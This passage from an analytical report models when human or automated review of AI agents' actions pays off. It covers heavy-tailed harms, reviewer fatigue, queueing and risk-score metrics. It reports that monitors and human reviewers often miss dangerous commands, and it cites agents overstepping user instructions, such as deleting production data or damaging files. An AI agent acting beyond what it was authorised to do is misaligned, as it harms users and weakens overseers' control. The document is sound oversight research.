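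Evans and Verlander (1997) object in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, using the table's figures, the company without review has 0.38 harms a year of $1 million or more, nearly twice what the steeper limit allows. If it split the low tier into two divisions and applied the limit to each, both would pass at that size, even though the total risk would be the same.

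Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, which means deciding how bad each size of loss is and then taking the average. Suppose that a harm r times the smallest one counts as r^β times as bad. The same steps as before give a threshold on the score of

(c/d) × (α − β)/α, for α above β.

With β = 1, this is the original formula. With β = 1.2, a harm 100 times as large counts as about 250 times as bad, and the threshold at α = 1.5 falls from $1.67 to $1.00. That equals the score of a low-tier action, so a fairly mild aversion to large losses is enough for review of these actions to break even. This rule treats a risk the same way however the company divides up its operations. But once β reaches α, the expected weighted harm is infinite again and the threshold is zero. A company that counted harms by their square would have this problem at every tail index from 0.7 to 2.

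#### The chance of ruin

A company may care most about surviving. If it has $10 million in reserves and α is 1.25, the low tier produces on average 0.038 harms a year large enough to exhaust them. The chance of at least one such harm in a year is 1 − e^(−0.038), or about 3.7%. Reviewing the low tier reduces it to about 0.8%. Over ten years, the chance falls from 32% to 7%.

These figures include only single losses large enough to ruin the company. The low tier costs $6 million in an average year, so several smaller harms could also exhaust the reserves. The true chance of ruin is therefore higher unless the company's income covers those smaller harms.

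At α = 1.25, the loss prevented covers the cost of reviewing the tier, so the company reduces its chance of ruin at no net cost. With a lighter tail, review costs more than the loss it prevents. The table shows the net cost of review divided by the reduction in the chance of ruin.

| Tail index (α) | Yearly chance of a ruinous loss, without review | With review | Yearly cost of review minus loss prevented | Net cost per ruin avoided |
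|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.02% | $2.88 million | $3 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 0.24% | $1.92 million | $200 million |
| 1.3 | 3.0% | 0.6% | $0.64 million | $27 million |
| 1.25 | 3.7% | 0.8% | $0 | $0 |

The last column shows how much the company would have to value its survival, on top of the money the harm itself costs, for review to be worthwhile. If bankruptcy would cost its owners a further $50 million in future profits, they should review the low tier at α = 1.3 but not at α = 1.5. Concern about ruin therefore changes the decision only when expected loss alone comes close to justifying review.

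A rule that only kept the chance of ruin below 1% a year would require review at α = 1.5 regardless of cost. That could itself ruin the company, which would use up its reserves in about two years if it had to pay for review out of them. The rule also counts a $9 million loss as acceptable and a $1 billion loss as no worse than a $10 million one, even though other people would bear the additional $990 million.

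At α = 1.5, raising reserves from $10 million to about $29 million lowers the chance of a ruinous loss as much as reviewing the whole low tier does. That review has a net cost of $1.92 million a year, so holding the extra $19 million is better if it costs the company less than about 10% a year.

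## Review cost, limited attention and imperfect reviewers

So far, we have assumed that a review costs $4 and that reviewers stop 80% of the harmful actions they see, however many reviews the company does. In practice, both figures depend on how busy the reviewers are. A team with a long queue takes longer to answer, which raises the cost of each review, and people who have approved hundreds of harmless requests tend to start approving them without reading them. A company that lowers its threshold to review more actions can therefore end up stopping fewer harmful ones.

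### What goes into the cost

The example's $4 review cost could be $3 for three minutes of a reviewer's time, at $60 an hour, plus $1 for delaying the agent's work. This figure leaves out the cost of good actions that reviewers wrongly stop, which can be more than the cost of the time and delay combined.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens. With a prompt that described only the next action, the median decision took 16.3 seconds, and volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests and refused 8% of the legitimate ones. The most helpful screen also repeated the user's original restriction and linked the request to the earlier steps behind it. With that screen, decisions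 took 33.2 seconds, and volunteers stopped 76% of the unsafe requests but refused 14% of the legitimate ones.

At $60 an hour, the plain prompt uses 27 cents of a reviewer's time and the fuller screen 55 cents. If a good action is worth $50, wrong refusals add $4.17 and $7.08 respectively, which is more than 90% of each screen's cost. Both screens then break even at an expected loss of about $10, and the fuller screen is better above that. If a refused agent can usually find another route for $1, both break even below $1. The value of a refused action therefore matters far more than the reviewer's wage. The refusal rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

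### The price of a full queue

Suppose the company's reviewers have time for exactly 1,000 reviews a month, enough for the high tier and nothing else. To review one low-tier action, they must skip a high-tier one, and that review would have prevented $160 of loss for $4. The $156 they give up is the *shadow price* of a review, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the reviewer's time. If λ is the shadow price, an action deserves review when

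L > (c + λ)/d.

With λ = $156, the threshold is $200, which equals the expected loss of a high-tier action. When reviewers have time to spare, λ is zero and the threshold returns to $5.

Real actions arrive one at a time, so an extra review usually delays other reviews instead of cancelling them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait in a queue with random arrivals. If ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, it is

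wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time,

where v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. With three-minute reviews and v = 1, an action waits 3 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%. A few very long reviews also raise v, which lengthens the wait for everyone even if the average review takes no longer. At ρ = 1 the queue grows without limit. The high tier needs 50 hours of review a month, but both tiers together need 5,050, or about 32 people working full time.

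Two models from 2026 work out how the threshold should respond.

#### Wang and Rachev: backlog and drift

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a system that scores each task and either handles it automatically or sends it to a team of people. If V(q) is the lowest expected future cost with q tasks in the queue, the system should send a task to the team when

expected loss ≥ c + V(q + 1) − V(q).

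The last two terms are the shadow price, the extra future cost of having one more task in the queue. If the cost of delay grows at least in proportion to the queue, the shadow price never falls as the queue lengthens. The threshold therefore rises with the backlog, and the system automatically handles some tasks that it would have sent to a person if the queue were shorter.

Their system also drifts between reliable and unreliable periods. During an unreliable period, a task with the same score has a higher expected loss, which is a reason to lower the score threshold. But more tasks will soon need review, so the shadow price may rise, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if, for every score and queue length, the expected loss rises by at least as much as the shadow price. This condition is hard to meet. In their simulation, a task with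 a score of zero has no expected loss in either period, so the condition holds only if unreliable periods never raise the shadow price. The threshold still fell in the simulation.

The simulation compared their policy with a fixed threshold. Adjusting to the queue alone cut the average cost from 58.37 to 27.00, and adjusting to drift as well cut it only to 26.05, although it nearly halved the rate of severe errors, from 4.65% to 2.54%. The comparison flatters the adjustable policies. With the fixed threshold, the system held an average of 0.22 tasks, which suggests that its five reviewers were busy only about 4% of the time. (The simulation's total capacity is also misstated as 7.5 tasks a minute, when five reviewers at 1.2 each can handle 6.)

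Wang and Rachev also identify a problem that changing the threshold cannot solve. If a safety standard requires review of every action above a certain risk, and reviewing those actions takes more time than the team has, the company must hire reviewers, give the agent less to do, break the standard or let the queue grow indefinitely. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers the governance of AI output where errors can have severe consequences, proposes regulating entry to the review queue much as a congestion charge regulates traffic.

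#### Bartolucci and Vivo: less time for each review

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer also decides how long to spend on each piece of AI work. A draft has a probability π of containing an error, and an error that escapes costs K. After a review of length r, the probability of an error is πe^(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs θ, including the delay to everything else in the queue, the total cost is

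θr + Kπe^(−κr).

The first hour of review reduces this cost only if κKπ is greater than θ. The reviewer should therefore check a draft when

π > θ/(κK),

and should stop once the remaining probability of error has fallen to the same level.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare a normal workload with one in which risky drafts are more common. The share of time the reviewer is busy rises only from 50% to 62%, but the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with an error probability of 0.5 would get 0.77 hours of review under the normal workload and 0.21 hours under the riskier one. The catch rate for such drafts would fall from 79% to 34%, even though the reviewer is neither tired nor careless, because it is rational to check less thoroughly when the queue is longer.

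This seems to contradict Wang and Rachev, whose threshold falls when the system becomes less reliable. But their threshold applies to a score that has become too low, while Bartolucci and Vivo's applies to the actual probability of error. Suppose a faulty update triples the expected loss behind every score, and the extra review work raises the threshold on expected loss from $5 to $10. An action that scores $3.33 now has an expected loss of $10, so the threshold on the score falls from $5 to $3.33, even though reviewers have become more selective.

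An agent whose confidence better predicts its errors can also reduce the number of cases people need to review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and sent the audits where each agent was least confident to a person. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

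### How many dangerous actions people stop

The most direct evidence on catch rates comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, which compared how well people and auto mode, its automated check for Claude Code, catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

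Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Some of the fall may be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a live database. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the low tier's harms begin with actions that look routine.

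Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every level of severity the company tested.

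This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. It covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often either kind of session goes wrong overall. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both results, which it published a week before making auto mode the default for many customers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan. The day after the results came out, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode beats constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

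Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied every action in an agent's simulated day. They stopped 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and 6% of those it required. The table shows the break-even harm of a $4 review at each catch rate.

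| Experiment | Unsafe requests | Catch rate | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% | $29 |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 in 12 | 45% | $8.89 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | 60% | $6.71 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 6 in 12 | 76% | $5.27 |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. For example, Yan's unsafe requests included some that many people would welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the catch rate was by far the lowest where unsafe requests were rarest, and harmful actions are even rarer in the running example. A full-time reviewer who spent three minutes on each low-tier action would see a harmful one about every two and a half years. None of these experiments tested attention when harmful actions were nearly that rare, so 80% is an optimistic assumption for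 the low tier.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing the low tier would save more than it cost only if the tail index were below about 1.04. In the high tier, each review would still prevent $27 of loss for $4, but blocking the action without review would then be cheaper unless the action was worth more than about $177.

### A cheap automated check

An automated check can cover every action because it costs little to run and isn't subject to fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a check with two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

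The fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from the company's own work, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the fast filter alone to 17% with both stages.

Suppose either version of the check costs 2 cents per action, and wrongly blocking a good action costs $50. The table applies these figures to the low tier at α = 1.25.

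| Who checks the low tier | Monthly cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything and catch 80% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| People review everything and catch 13.6% | $400,000 | $68,000 | −$332,000 |
| People review what the fast filter flags and catch 80% of the harm in it | $36,000 | $374,000 | $338,000 |
| The two-stage check decides alone | $22,000 | $415,000 | $393,000 |

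The two-stage check breaks even at an expected loss of about 27 cents per action, so it would be worth running on low-tier actions even with a light tail. The best threshold for human review then depends on the expected loss that remains after the check. For a low-tier action, the check reduces the expected loss from $5 to 85 cents, which is far too little to justify a $4 review. A high-tier action still has an expected loss of $34, and a careful reviewer would prevent $27 of it.

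These gains depend on the check catching the kind of action that causes large losses. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's intention was clear but the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81% of those it should have blocked. The test was deliberately difficult, so this isn't the miss rate for ordinary work, but an instruction with a vague target could plausibly lead to a disaster. With a miss rate of 81%, the check would still gain $73,000 a month in the low tier but leave $405,000 of expected loss. The annual chance of a single harm above $10 million would fall only from 3.7% to 3.0%, compared with 0.6% at a miss rate of 17%.

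Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The company advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

Adding a person after the check may help less than it seems. That person is worth paying for only if they notice problems the check misses. In the August experiment, auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers stopped only 6 of them, or 5%. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, testers would have stopped about 16. At a 5% catch rate, a $4 review after the check breaks even only when the remaining expected loss reaches about $77, well above the high tier's $34.

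### When more reviews make each one worse

The company can't choose its threshold and its catch rate separately if the catch rate depends on the number of reviews. At α = 1.1, a low-tier action has an expected loss of $11. Reviewing the whole tier would cost $400,000 a month and, if the catch rate didn't fall, prevent $880,000 of loss, a gain of $480,000. But the number of reviews would rise from 1,000 to 101,000, and if the same reviewers handle both tiers, any loss of attention would also affect the high tier.

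| Catch rate after the change | Gain or loss in the low tier | Change in the high tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $480,000 | $0 | $480,000 |
| 60% | $260,000 | −$40,000 | $220,000 |
| 40% | $40,000 | −$80,000 | −$40,000 |
| 24% | −$136,000 | −$112,000 | −$248,000 |

The change is worthwhile only if the catch rate stays above about 43%. The last row lowers the catch rate by roughly the same proportion as the fall Anthropic's testers showed between the start of a session and the fiftieth prompt. At α = 1.25, reviewing both tiers just breaks even with a catch rate of 80%, so any loss of attention would make it a net loss.

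Smaller changes to the threshold carry the same hidden cost. Suppose every additional 1,000 reviews a month lowers the catch rate by one percentage point. One more review then lowers it by 0.001 points, which lets through another $2 of harm when $200,000 of expected loss is already under review. Including this harm, the review costs $6, so the threshold rises from $5 to $7.50.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same effect with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, after which its reliability fell by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%.

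| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. Turan presents this as a consequence of the assumed fatigue curve, not a measurement of real people. The percentages shouldn't guide a real threshold, because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, the reviewer never recovered from fatigue, and every dangerous action that got through counted equally, whatever damage it would do. With heavy-tailed harms, the best share to review would depend mainly on whether the reviewer saw the potentially ruinous actions before tiring.

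It is also unclear which actions should count as dangerous. Turan labelled all 125 actions alone, then had a language model label them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because a model played all three, this figure doesn't measure how much people disagree. But a company that measures its own catch rate will face the same difficulty, because some apparent misses will be cases where the reviewer accepted a risk that the labeller would not.

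People who get too many prompts may stop reviewing altogether, so a threshold set too low can leave even the riskiest actions unreviewed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

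Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily help them catch more bad actions. In another group of Yan's study, a model approved the actions it judged safe, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. People spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but stopped 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The kind of decision may also matter. Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different plan rather than a danger the user noticed.

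The company can protect the high tier by giving the low tier its own reviewers. At α = 1.1, if those reviewers caught only 40% of harmful actions while the high tier's team still caught 80%, reviewing the low tier would gain $40,000 a month instead of losing $40,000.

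## Why an accurate risk score can still mislead

Reviewers see only the actions that score above the threshold, so even a perfect reviewer can't stop a disastrous action that scores below it. Companies usually judge a score by how many harmful actions it picks out. When harms are heavy-tailed, a score can pick out most of the harmful actions and still miss the few that cause most of the financial losses.

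### Two scores and eleven harms

In the running example, eleven actions would do harm in an average month if nobody reviewed them. Suppose ten cost $20,000 each and one costs $500,000, for a total of $700,000. The company is choosing between two scores, each of which would flag 1,000 of the month's 101,000 actions for review. Score A flags the ten smaller harms and misses the large one. Score B flags the large one and five of the smaller ones.

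| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 10 of 11 (91%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Loss flagged | $200,000 (29%) | $600,000 (86%) |
| Loss prevented if reviewers stop 80% | $160,000 | $480,000 |

The reviews cost $4,000 with either score, so a company that chose Score A for its higher hit rate would lose an extra $320,000 a month.

The gap between the two scores depends on the size of the large harm. At $100,000, the smallest harm in the low tier, both scores would flag two-thirds of the loss. At $10 million, Score A would flag 2% of the loss and Score B would flag 99%.

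### What the usual measures count

*Accuracy* is the share of actions that a score classifies correctly. It is 99.02% for Score A and 99.01% for Score B. A score that flagged nothing would be more accurate than either, at 99.99%, because almost every action is harmless.

*Recall*, the share of harmful actions that a score flags, is 91% for Score A and 55% for Score B. The harmless majority of actions doesn't affect recall, so a score that flags nothing has a recall of zero.

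Both figures depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful actions flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve (*AUC*) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. If each score ranks the harms it catches above 99.5% of harmless actions and the harms it misses in the middle, the AUC is 0.95 for Score A and 0.77 for Score B.

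Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, use ROC curves to compare forecasters of political events. On their approximate curves, ordinary forecasters who correctly predict half of the events that happen also wrongly predict 31% of the events that don't. For "superforecasters", the best performers in forecasting tournaments, that figure is 16%.

A score with the superforecasters' skill could be valuable in the low tier at α = 1.25, where reviewing everything only breaks even. The company could review about 16,000 actions for $64,000 and catch half of the harmful ones. If those actions accounted for half of the losses, the reviews would prevent $200,000 of loss. But a score with the same AUC could catch mostly the smaller harms. If those accounted for less than 16% of the losses, the reviews would cost more than they saved.

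*Calibration* is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes it using a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

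where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In the low tier, the Brier score barely distinguishes a correct forecast from a reckless one. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 for every action beats a forecast of zero by one ten-billionth.

All these measures depend only on each action's score and whether it did harm. They would be the same if the $500,000 harm had cost $20,000 or $500 million. Similarly, auto mode's 17% miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real cases is a share of cases, and the share of the loss it missed could be much higher or lower.

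### The right probability and the wrong loss

Suppose the company has a perfectly calibrated score, which gives each low-tier action a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm and each high-tier action a 1 in 100 chance. To estimate an action's expected cost, the company multiplies its probability of harm by the average cost of a harm across both tiers, which is $700,000/11, or about $63,600.

| | Low tier | High tier |
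|---|---|---|
| Predicted expected loss per action | $0.64 | $636 |
| True expected loss per action | $5 | $200 |
| Predicted monthly loss | $63,600 | $636,400 |
| True expected monthly loss | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The prediction is about eight times too low in the low tier and three times too high in the high tier. The two errors cancel exactly in the total, so checking only the total would not reveal them.

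The company would make poor decisions in both tiers. It would consider actions far too safe to review in the low tier, where review breaks even. It would also block high-tier actions worth $50 instead of reviewing them, because $636 is well above the $230 threshold for blocking.

A better check groups actions by predicted expected loss and compares the predicted and actual loss in each group. This check would eventually expose the error here, but the low tier's losses vary so much from month to month that it would need far more data than a check on frequencies.

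### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended losses

Taleb argues that psychologists and economists have long treated skill at yes-or-no forecasts as if it were skill at handling losses of any size. A yes-or-no forecast gives the probability that a loss X exceeds some level K. It is tempting to multiply the two and treat

K × P(X > K)

as the expected loss from such events. But this is correct only if every loss above K costs exactly K.

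Counting every harm above a threshold as equal to the threshold underestimates the expected loss from those harms. With a bell curve, the error is small and shrinks as events get rarer. Taleb calculates that the true figure is 1.36 times the estimate for an event with a 1 in 10 chance, and 1.08 times for a 1 in 1,000 chance. With a Pareto law, the true figure is α/(α−1) times the estimate, however rare the event. At α = 1.25, a forecaster who knew the exact chance of a harm above $1 million, but counted each such harm as $1 million, would underestimate the loss from such harms by a factor of five.

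Frequency and loss can even move in opposite directions, which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* sums up as "payoff swamps probability". Taleb considers a lognormal distribution whose spread, σ, increases while its mean stays the same. By his formulas, raising σ from 1 to 3 reduces the share of harms that are above average from 31% to 7%, but increases their share of the total loss from 69% to 93%. A manager who tracked only the number of above-average harms would think the agent was getting safer.

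He also cites XIV, an exchange-traded note that collapsed in February 2018 after a jump in market volatility. In his simplified version, the note earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the market's move in standard deviations, and its managers predict that the average move will be below 1. If the market moves by 1 on five days and by 0 on two, the average is 0.71 and the note gains 2. If it moves by 0 on six days and by 5 on the seventh, the average is still 0.71, so the prediction is still correct, but the note loses 18.

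Taleb concludes that risk managers should change what they stand to lose instead of trying to forecast better. That is good advice when they can follow it, but someone with 1,000 reviews to allocate still needs to know which actions are more likely to do harm.

#### Forecasting the whole distribution

Tetlock and colleagues were replying to a later paper, in which Taleb and his co-authors dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way to estimate extreme risks. They answer that the tournaments were meant to give the US intelligence community better answers to questions that would soon be settled, not to estimate extreme risks, and that the organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Forecasters could instead give probabilities for the full range of outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest grading these forecasts with a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises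 anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. With this score, the forecast of zero for every low-tier action would get an infinite penalty the first time one did harm.

They also argue that Taleb's approach relies on hidden probability judgments. If nobody may judge how likely a catastrophe is, anyone with a vivid worst-case story can veto a technology. A company would have the same problem if it sent every action that could conceivably cause a disaster to a reviewer.

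The low tier shows how much a fuller forecast could help. Suppose the score gives the correct chance of a harm above $100,000, above $1 million and above $10 million, and no harm can exceed $100 million. The expected loss per action is about $1.80 if every harm is at the bottom of its range and $18 if every harm is at the top, so the company still can't tell whether it is above the $5 break-even harm. With a forecast at every doubling from $100,000 upwards, about ten in all, the highest possible expected loss would be only twice the lowest. A review decision doesn't need an exact figure, although Taleb is right that no finite set of yes-or-no bets can exactly reproduce an open-ended loss.

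Tetlock and colleagues answer Taleb's logical objection, but not the practical one that people may be unable to make such forecasts well. They accept that AUC becomes unstable when tails are heavy. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters help with extreme risks, and that the benefit probably shrinks towards zero as events get rarer. In the running example, the chance that a low-tier action does more than $10 million of harm is about 1 in 32 million.

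### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations account for severity with a *risk matrix*, a grid that assigns a rating to each combination of likelihood band and severity band. The company in the running example might use this one.

| Chance of harm | Below $10,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | Above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High |
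| Below 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium |

An action with a 1 in 9,000 chance of doing $11,000 of harm gets a medium rating, and its expected loss is $1.22. An action with a 1 in 11,000 chance of doing $900,000 of harm gets a low rating, and its expected loss is $82. The matrix ranks the smaller risk above one that is 67 times as large because each band groups very different numbers together.

Tony Cox examined such errors in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. When likelier harms tend to be less severe, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking.

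For example, suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and add up to 0.75 for every risk, and that a matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is in the lower half of both scales, so it gets a low rating, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets a medium rating, with an expected loss of 0.035. Every low-rated risk in this set has a higher expected loss than every medium-rated one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than random ordering would.

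The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, since many situations combine frequent small risks with rare large ones. The running example is one such situation. Its matrix would rate every low-tier action as low, but would not show that 100,000 of these actions can together cost $500,000 a month.

Julian Talbot (2018) lists Cox's objections but still finds risk matrices useful for getting quick results from a workshop and for presenting data. His defence is reasonable when a group is sorting a few dozen hazards and can discuss any rating that looks wrong. It is much weaker for an agent's gateway, which would apply the same ratings thousands of times a day with nobody to question them. A company could still use a matrix for a first sort if it then calculates the expected loss of actions near the boundaries and adds up the losses in each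 cell.

### Evaluating a score in money

The simplest alternative to recall is *money-weighted recall*, the share of the total loss that comes from flagged actions. Score B is ahead on this measure, by 86% to 29%. But the measure excludes the cost of reviews, so a company could raise it to 100% by reviewing everything.

Fraud analysts also use a measure called *savings*, which does include that cost. It compares the total cost of using a score with the total cost of checking nothing or checking everything, whichever is lower.

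| Policy | Cost of reviews | Harm that gets through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Review everything | $404,000 | $140,000 | $544,000 |
| Use Score A | $4,000 | $540,000 | $544,000 |
| Use Score B | $4,000 | $220,000 | $224,000 |

Score A has 91% recall, but using it costs as much as reviewing every action without a score, so its savings are zero. Score B saves 59%.

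A company can also account for the size of harms when it trains a score. Ordinary training treats every missed harm as equally bad. Training with *case-specific costs* weights each mistake by its own cost, so missing the $500,000 harm is as bad as missing 25 of the $20,000 harms. Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one applies the same idea to a decision. Alternatively, the company can train one model to predict the probability of harm and another to predict its size, then multiply their predictions.

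Heavy tails make these methods fragile. If the large harm had cost $10 million, it would carry 98% of the weight of all eleven harms, and the model might learn the incidental details of that one action instead of what makes actions dangerous. Weighting by the logarithm of the cost avoids this but removes most of the difference in severity, so a $500,000 harm would count only 1.3 times as much as a $20,000 one.

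Whether cards or credit transfers look riskier in European payment data depends on the measure. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, cards had the largest number of fraudulent transactions in 2024, but credit transfers had the largest losses, at €2.5 billion against €1.3 billion for cards. As a share of the money sent, fraud was far higher for cards, at 0.033% against 0.001% for credit transfers.

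### The European limits on unchecked payments

EU law already uses a fraud rate measured in money to limit the size of payments that can go through with lighter checks. Providers must normally apply "strong customer authentication", in which payers prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Under the current rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a provider can skip this step for a remote payment if the provider's fraud rate and the payment amount are both within set limits and a real-time analysis finds no warning signs, such as malware or unusual spending.

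| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over 90 days. One fraud of €5,000 therefore counts as much as 100 frauds of €50. The calculation includes payments that went through full authentication, so a provider can't improve its rate by leaving out the payments it checked. If the rate is too high for two quarters in a row, the provider loses the exemption for that range of amounts until its rate stays within the limit for a full quarter.

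Multiplying each amount by its maximum fraud rate gives a rough expected loss for the largest exempt payment, which is 5 to 15 cents for cards and 1.5 to 2.5 cents for credit transfers. The rules work somewhat like a break-even harm because they allow larger unchecked payments only when fraud is rarer. The match is approximate because the fraud rate is an average over all payments, and large payments may be more or less likely than small ones to be fraudulent.

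The limits are likely to stay in place for some time. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a replacement regulation on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives a provisional date of 14 December 2026 for Parliament's vote, and most provisions would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* reports that the agreed text keeps the exemption for low-risk payments. The detailed criteria could still change, since Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect new technical standards a year after the regulation enters into force.

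A company could copy this design for an agent that issues refunds, by letting it pay up to $100 without review and raising the limit only while losses stay low as a share of the money paid out. That share is likely to fluctuate sharply, because one large loss can change it a lot. For a provider with €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, a single €100,000 fraud would use up the whole allowance for the €500 limit. The design is also hard to extend to commands and configuration changes, because an action such as deleting records doesn't come with a known amount, as a payment does.

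The company also shouldn't judge its checks by comparing checked payments with unchecked ones. In the EBA and ECB data, credit transfers that went through strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those that didn't, probably because providers apply it to larger or riskier transfers. Similarly, a risk score that is better at finding dangerous actions will make the reviewed group look worse.

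### When the test set contains no disaster

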